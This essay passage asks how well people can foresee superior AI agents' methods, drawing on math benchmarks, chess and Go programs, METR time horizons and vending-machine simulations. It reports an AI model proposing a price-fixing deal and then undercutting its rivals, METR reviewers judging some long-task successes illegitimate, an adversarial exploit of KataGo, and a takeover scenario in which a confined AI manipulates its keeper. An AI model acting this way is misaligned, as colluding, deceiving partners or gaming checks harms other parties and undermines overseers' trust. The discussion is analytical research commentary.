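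### A proof that needed no distant field

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom had chosen them for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's web page that tracks them, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

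Some of Astra's solutions used only elementary methods. One proves a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós about graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For example, a graph with 10 points and at least 11 edges contains every tree with 4 points.

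The proof considers every possible ordering of the n points and counts the cases in which an edge joins the first point to some later one. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! such cases. An inductive argument shows that a graph that lacks some tree with k points can have at most (k − 2)n! of them. Therefore

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must contain the tree.

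Every specialist in the subject knows how to count orderings and argue by induction. They lacked the idea, so adding experts from other fields to the panel would not have helped. At least one of the other solutions may be different. It concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. Bloom considers it the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

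Repeated attempts show how well an observer could have predicted Astra by running it beforehand. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments for each. For these two conjectures, one trial run would have been a good guide to whether Astra would succeed again, but not as good a guide to which argument it would use. Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, so a single trial run would probably have failed and led an observer to think Astra couldn't prove it.

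Adamczewski and Bloom did not ask specialists to predict the methods, so their benchmark does not directly test whether specialists could have foreseen them. They also warn that novelty is hard to judge, since even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to assess the nature of the solutions.

### Proofs that few people have read

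In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published summaries of some of the reasoning but not the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the prompts suggested an approach. Early reactions mostly concerned the results' importance. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, for example, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that one of them would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. His comment does not show whether specialists could have foreseen the method.

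Nobody appears to have tested this, although the release made a test possible. Researchers could have given the problem statements to specialists who hadn't read the manuscripts, and asked them to predict whether each conjecture was true and which methods would settle it. They could then have revealed one hint at a time, as Gowers suggests. The test becomes harder to run as more specialists read the manuscripts.

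In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result shows why the outcome and the method need separate forecasts. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Mathematicians believe the model's 166-page proof is correct, but say they have learned very little from it so far.

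At least one specialist may have foreseen part of the method. According to Hindustan Times, an academic who collaborates with a researcher at Anthropic has raised the possibility that OpenAI's model used results he had not yet published. OpenAI denies this. If his approach resembles the model's, he had anticipated part of the proof whether or not the model used his work.

### The disputed enzyme

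In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents narrowed these to 3,500 and then to 20, and noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the pattern next to its gene.

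Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years without publishing. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the group had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he fears that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team cannot see them. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that, according to Mestre, his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

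Whether Claude used Mestre's work affects who deserves the credit, but for foreseeability it matters more that the work existed. If Mestre's account is right, at least one group of specialists had reached the finding by a similar route and could have recognised it immediately. A panel that relied on published papers would still have missed it. Anthropic's scientists could predict the general plan because they had told the agents to look for interesting new examples of the enzyme. But nobody asked other specialists beforehand which enzymes they would examine or what they would look for nearby.

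The importance of the discovery is also uncertain. Researchers have not established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

### Counting ideas

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* measures how many coherent, distinct ideas a model can propose, which might seem closer to foreseeability. The test gives models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to deliver gene-editing machinery into specific types of cell. For each question, a model keeps proposing ideas until one is incoherent or too similar to earlier ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 valid ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it.

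An idea counts as new in this test if a text-comparison program and another language model acting as judge find that it differs from the same model's earlier answers. A model could therefore score well by listing methods that every specialist knows. Researchers would have to collect specialists' own lists first and compare them with the model's to find out how many of its ideas the specialists would have missed.

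## Deeper search and better judgement

Specialists in graph theory already knew every technique that Astra used to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, so a missing fact doesn't explain why they hadn't found the proof. Board games are a clearer case, because both players see the whole position and know all the rules. An agent can still surprise an observer by looking further ahead than she does (*search*) or by being better at telling which positions are good (*judgement*).

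Suppose an observer considers giving up a rook for a bishop, but rejects the move because she looks four moves ahead and finds herself behind in material. A machine with deeper search plays it because it searches twelve moves ahead and finds that it wins the rook back. A machine with better judgement might search only four moves ahead and reach the same position as the observer, but rate it highly because the enemy king is exposed.

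More time would help her against the deeper searcher, because she could follow its line to the end. It might not help against the better judge, because she could study the final position for an hour and still think it was bad. She can therefore find out which advantage she faces by studying a surprising move for as long as she likes and seeing whether she changes her mind.

Search and judgement can partly replace each other, and real chess programs use some of each. A player who could search to the end of every game would need no judgement, only the ability to recognise checkmate. A player with perfect judgement could look one move ahead and choose the best position.

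### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In 2017 DeepMind held a match between two chess programs that combined search and judgement in very different proportions. Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship, rated positions by features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. These ratings were crude, but Stockfish made up for that by searching an enormous number of positions.

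AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Its search uses these numbers to focus on the most promising moves. Training moved the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves its search had preferred.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. In 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

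ChessBase's *The future is here* estimated that Stockfish running 900 times slower would search roughly eight moves less deep, so each extra move of depth multiplies the work by about 2.3.

According to chess24, critics of the match complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores, and that the fixed minute per move kept it from managing its own time. DeepMind answered with a longer match, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish used the same number of cores as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

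AlphaZero won the longer match by a smaller margin than the original one. Its score of 64% in the original match corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, and its 57.5% in the longer match corresponds to a lead of about 52. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

The number of positions AlphaZero examined understates how much computation it did. Its neural network needed far more arithmetic to rate a position than Stockfish's formula did, and it ran on special chips that Stockfish could not use. The match shows that examining a thousand times as many positions was not enough to make up for rating them less well, but it does not show that good judgement takes little computation.

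In several games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. A program that rates positions largely by material will tend to reject such a move unless its search reaches far enough ahead to find the advantage. However, a player can lose to moves she foresaw, as the slower player in StarCraft does, and neither paper reports how often Stockfish would have predicted AlphaZero's next move. Researchers could measure this by running Stockfish on each position where it was AlphaZero's turn and comparing the two programs' moves.

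### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a board of 361 points to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with move 37 of the second game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw this move.

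AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, and one of its networks estimated how likely a human player was to choose each move. Envisioning's *Move 37* gives the estimate for this move as roughly one in ten thousand. At least 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked it about 30 times as often as that estimate implies. On Gowers's scale, a hint that revealed the move would have contained about 13 bits.

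AlphaGo's search favoured moves that people were likely to play, so an unlikely move started at a disadvantage. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have received a very high value to overcome this. The value came partly from a network that estimated who would win and partly from quick simulated games played to the end. Search and judgement both contributed, and nobody can tell from the move alone which mattered more.

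The figure of one in ten thousand is a program's estimate of what experts would play, and nobody had asked the experts. Most of the empty points on a Go board are moves that no expert would consider, and these get tiny probabilities too, so we can't tell from the figure whether a professional would have overlooked move 37 or considered and rejected it. People remember the move because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often AlphaGo surprised them.

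### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If an agent's moves are surprising because its judgement is better, an observer might learn to foresee them by learning to judge as it does. She would already share some concepts with the agent. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games.

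Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had also examined. The network's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, z. They searched for a simple set of weights v, most of them zero, such that

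v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. These weights measure something that the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. Schut and colleagues call this a concept.

They then kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know it but could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

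Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each worked on some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores directly measure how well the grandmasters could foresee its moves.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
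|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If studying had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the players may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves. Even that habit would help an observer, because she would stop dismissing such moves too quickly.

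In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, where a pawn could attack it, and planned to retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward, which weakened the enemy king's position enough that AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Grandmasters know that provoking a weakness can be useful, but this one did not see that it was worth doing here.

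Explaining a move helps an observer foresee later ones only if there is a pattern to learn. A thief who opens a safe by noticing that people use their birthdays as codes can explain the trick in one sentence, and others can try it on the next safe. If he tries all 10,000 codes instead, he can tell the owner which one worked, but that won't help anyone open another safe. Similarly, an observer can check a move that depends on a long calculation without getting better at foreseeing the next one.

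Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a student could learn from examples, so their results do not show what share of AlphaZero's surprising moves people could learn to foresee. Even after studying, the champions missed more than half of the moves. More practice might have helped with some of these, but others may have depended on calculations too long for any person.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

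Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The study rated each move with KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, by comparing the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after KataGo's choice. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

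The study measured novelty by finding the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the data. This point tends to come later as the record grows, because there are more earlier games that a new one could match. After 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The new moves also became better. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Once the programs had arrived, the gap was 0.09 points.

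The players had probably learned something that they could apply to unfamiliar positions, because memorising the programs' moves can hardly explain how their play improved. About 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had already left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

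The study has no comparison group, because the whole profession encountered the programs at about the same time. It also uses KataGo as the judge, so players who copied the preferences of such programs would score better even where those preferences were mistaken. This second problem matters less for foresight, since someone who shares a program's preferences can predict it better whether or not those preferences are right.

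Shin and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict a program's moves, so their evidence about foresight is indirect. It suggests that professionals could learn to use many of the ideas that surprised them in 2016. But they learned from programs they could consult as often as they liked. An observer would have less chance to learn from an agent she had never seen act, or one that changed its methods every few months.

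### Superhuman programs that lost to weak players

A program with excellent overall judgement can still make serious mistakes. In the one game that Lee Sedol won, AlphaGo had been ahead until Lee played move 78. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that won over 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

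The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, rather than by playing well. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues let KataGo search for much longer before each move. They measured the search in visits, which are roughly the number of positions KataGo adds to its analysis before each move.

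| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The final figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but the extra search clearly did not solve the problem. The attacker used only 600 visits per move and gained nothing from using more.

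This tests search more cleanly than the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, because KataGo's network stayed the same throughout. A likely explanation is that KataGo uses this network to rate the position at the end of every line it examines. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, examining more lines repeats the mistake until one of them reaches the capture.

Every stone the attacker placed was visible to KataGo, and most of the attacker's strange moves were bad. A strong player who assumes that a weak opponent's odd moves are blunders will nearly always be right. KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not help it recognise when that assumption was wrong.

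The weaker player, by contrast, could foresee the stronger one's moves. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker access to a copy of KataGo's network, which it could use to predict KataGo's replies. A chess novice would get the same help from a second copy of her opponent. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the plan from records of the attacker's games. He then used it without computer assistance to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

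Pelrine only needed to know that KataGo would make one particular mistake, not every move it would make. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which is only that a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. An observer may therefore find a superior agent most predictable in the situations it consistently misjudges, if she can identify them.

KataGo's developers have tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version, which used 4,096 visits.

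*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After the developers added examples of that attack to KataGo's training, another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was using 65,536 visits. This attacker built a larger, more oblong ring. The extra training seems to have made attacks more difficult and perhaps reduced their variety, but it did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general. People can easily play correctly against the shapes inside the rings.

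Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Years of expert study are therefore not enough to rule out such a weakness in an agent.

### Whether speed or numbers can replace judgement

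Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce better judgement. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. If not, a faster human-level mind may likewise never have an idea that people could not have had, and people trying to foresee its plans would mainly need more time.

Some of the game results support Vinge, because searching more was not enough without better judgement. KataGo still lost most of its games to the attacker when it searched about 2,400 times as many positions with the same network. Stockfish's greater speed did not make up for its cruder ratings of positions.

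Speed can replace judgement entirely if the game is small enough. Players can fill the nine squares of tic-tac-toe in at most 362,880 orders, and a program with no judgement can examine every one. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and making the program a million times faster helps only as much as reducing that number to 10^166.

AlphaZero's training supports the opposite conclusion. The program started with random moves, and 5,000 chips generated its practice games for about nine hours, which is roughly five years of work for one chip. By the end, its network judged positions well enough to beat Stockfish. The network had learned from the program's searches and finished games, so it could recognise a good position without repeating that work. KataGo learned in a similar way, and even without search it plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe.

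Vinge's dog cannot do this because it would spend the thousand years with much the same brain and could not write anything down. People have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they keep records and teach one another, so each generation can start with better ideas. A fast system might therefore develop better judgement if it can keep what it learns and build on it.

This gives some support to Bostrom's claim about indirect reach, that each form of superintelligence could in time build the others. As *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. A fast system that lacks this ability today has less direct reach, but it may still be able to design a successor that has the ability.

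The claim does not specify how long this would take. AlphaZero could improve within hours because the rules of chess decide who has won, and a computer can play a game very quickly. A system trying to improve its judgement about business strategy would have to wait years for each result, however fast it thought. Even in Go, where the rules also decide who has won, KataGo did not learn about the rings by playing against itself.

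It is harder to say whether running more copies of a system can substitute for judgement. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a sufficiently fast single system could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. Groups of people often gain from having different knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could try those approaches in turn. On this view, adding copies should help no more than making a single system faster.

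A reader of the guide is even more doubtful that greater numbers help. The reader says there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers today as in Mozart's time, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. By the reader's count, important discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much.

Others in the discussion reply that earlier scientists had easier discoveries to make. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within years a publishable experiment required several delicate layers, positioned exactly. The researcher also doubts that science would keep its present pace with only as many scientists as in the 1700s. Nobody in the discussion has data that could distinguish between these explanations, and the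 reader admits that the public may just pick one genius per generation. The argument is therefore weak evidence that having more scientists cannot produce better ideas.

AlphaZero's training suggests one way a fast or numerous system could become harder to understand. Its 5,000 chips worked in parallel, and all their games went into training one network. A group of copies that played as many games but never pooled the results would have stayed as weak as it was at the start. An observer who expects a fast or numerous system to remain understandable should therefore check whether it learns from its own results, and test it again whenever it has.

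## Long-range planning, where language models have been weakest

A chess program can plan twelve moves ahead because the board stays still while it thinks and the rules never change. Someone who runs a business has to pursue an aim for months while suppliers break promises and rivals react. Prunty and colleagues profiled language models and found that planning was among their weaker abilities. If models are still poor at it, an observer has less reason to fear a long hidden plan than the chess examples suggest. But she may find a model's actions harder to foresee, because they don't follow a plan that she could discover.

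### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the plan with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it with probability 90%. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second, so making errors ten times rarer allows plans to be ten times as long.

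This assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. If the less reliable agent notices and corrects nine of every ten mistakes in time, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the agent also completes the plan 90% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But some mistakes, such as a payment to a dishonest supplier, can't be repaired.

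The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent still got 1% of its steps wrong, but all the errors fell in one plan out of a hundred, it would complete 99% of its plans. To predict how an agent will do on a long plan, an observer therefore needs to know both how often it makes errors and whether they are spread across many plans or concentrated in a few.

### How long a task models can finish

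METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

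In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models a year later had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. It thought companies' unreleased models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

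On METR's curve, the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. They fall from 4 to 1 (80%) at 1.5 hours to even (50%) at 12 hours, which is three doublings. These two points determine the rest of the curve.

| Human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 11 minutes | 94% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

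The first row is only an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. But the table shows why an observer could not safely leave such a model alone for a day, even though it sometimes completes a day's work.

If the model's errors were spread evenly over its work, a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks would imply an 80% chance on tasks of 3 hours 52 minutes. The measured figure for 80% is much shorter, at 1.5 hours, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had already run GPT-5 on these tasks could have predicted the result for about two thirds of them.

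The horizons are rough estimates. METR's range for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 61 hours. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times would shorten leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and that their 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer. These corrections would change the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 8.4 hours and the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours to 1.8 hours, but METR stresses that they are very uncertain.

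Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the best models had reached in 2025. METR has since enlarged the collection, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger one as nearly saturated. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

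Horizons can be far shorter in other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. The time a task takes a human is also not always a good measure of how hard it is for a model. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with whether a model could do it.

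METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they involve little interaction with other people. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests models on a task closer to ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. The model must choose products, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries may come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500, pays a fee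 of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments.

TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led the rankings in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. Each run took between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the model kept a business going through thousands of decisions. But Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much. A model that lost track of the business would tend to go bankrupt or let its machine run empty. A model that makes a profit but falls this far short is more likely to be missing opportunities, for example by accepting poor prices from suppliers.

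AI agents have done less well with real businesses. Futurism describes an experiment in which one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Just over half a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did well in Vending-Bench 2. That result does not show that the newer model would have saved the kiosk, because the benchmark's simulated customers are unlikely to persuade an agent to make purchases like these.

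Developers can also rerun a simulated year from the beginning to learn which early decisions worked, which they can't do with a real year. Models may therefore improve much faster at running simulated businesses than real ones.

### Strategy against opponents

An agent can be good at finishing long jobs that somebody else has defined and still be poor at outwitting opponents. A builder who follows an architect's drawings for a year needs patience and care, but unlike a strategist, he doesn't have to allow for rivals who will respond to each move and may try to mislead him.

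In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version of its test, several models run rival machines and can email one another, trade and send money. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because all had human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that figure appears to come from the solo test.

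TechCrunch's account of the contest, quoted by Reece (2026), describes how Sol gained an edge. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

To illustrate with invented sales, suppose 300 customers split evenly between three machines charging the same price. At $2.15, each machine makes $65. If every customer goes to the cheapest machine, Sol makes $192 at $2.14 and the others make nothing. The advantage lasts only until the others cut their prices too, so the trick required looking a day or two ahead.

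Sol's rivals apparently did not expect it to undercut the price-fixing agreement, but an economist would have. Members of such agreements always have a reason to undercut them, and this temptation is a standard textbook example. The move was strategic, since it served Sol's aim at the others' expense, but it is not evidence of a strategy beyond human understanding. A lead of $400 in one round is also too small to show that Sol is the better strategist.

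For a stronger test of long-range strategy, researchers could look for moves that lose money for months before they pay off, such as selling at a loss all spring to drive a rival out before the busy summer. They could count such moves over many contests and check whether the models that make them win more often. They could also ask business people to predict the moves, to see whether the moves would take observers by surprise.

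### Why long plans may give AI little advantage

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that AI's main advantage will be in short-range work, even when systems become far more capable. They define short-range work as work whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. No one can confidently judge a long-range strategy, such as one to maximise a company's value over a decade, until it has been carried out. By this definition, most of METR's 12-hour tasks are short-range, so the growth in time horizons does not refute the argument.

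Barak and Edelman compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Because both companies have machines that can calculate, write software and check plans, the AI-run company can win only if its chief executive is better than a person at long-range strategy.

They doubt it would be much better, because the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead anyone looks. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but months ahead it does no better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence adds almost nothing to forecasts beyond a certain horizon.

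Barak and Edelman's evidence from people is weaker. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored 1.2 above. They conclude that long-range jobs depend less on the kind of intelligence these tests measure. But companies also choose executives for experience, charm and connections, and the same data show that executives of larger companies score higher than those of smaller ones. A reader of the essay adds that scientists make long plans too. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

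The argument also holds that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step. It will finish a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it has almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess allows few moves and always lets a player start again.

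The later growth in time horizons suggests that developers have found ways to train models on longer tasks than Barak and Edelman might have expected. They wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Rewarding partial progress can help where a computer can check the work, but not with the kind of business strategy Toner has in mind.

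### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Barak and Edelman compare long-range strategy to chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones. AI Impacts calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round posts of radius R = 2 centimetres, spaced at least L = 5 centimetres apart.

If the ball is off course by a small distance d, it strikes the post at a point that is shifted by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, and by the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next post it is off course by at least 2L/R times d. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. After N bounces it is

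d_N ≥ 5^N × d₀

where d₀ is the error at the start. An error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so the ball may miss the next post completely. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could foresee about three bounces. A machine a million times more precise could foresee only about twelve.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) disputes a particular kind of story about superintelligence. In this story, a confined AI makes a remark to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, and a long chain of such events ends with the AI in control of the world. The paper argues that no intelligence could plan this, because something in the chain will be too chaotic to predict. It suggests that parts of the human brain are also too chaotic to predict. People are still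 predictable in many ways, so the argument rules out plans that depend on the exact effect of one remark, but not ordinary persuasion.

This limit on prediction helps an observer who fears a plan that nobody could understand. Neither she nor the agent can foresee the thirteenth bounce of a pinball, so the agent cannot base a secret plan on it.

However, a good pinball player does not need to foresee the thirteenth bounce. AI Impacts notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. An agent might likewise choose plans that do not depend on chaotic events, and it could also correct its course along the way. The friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport does not have to predict every traffic jam, since he can take another road when he meets one.

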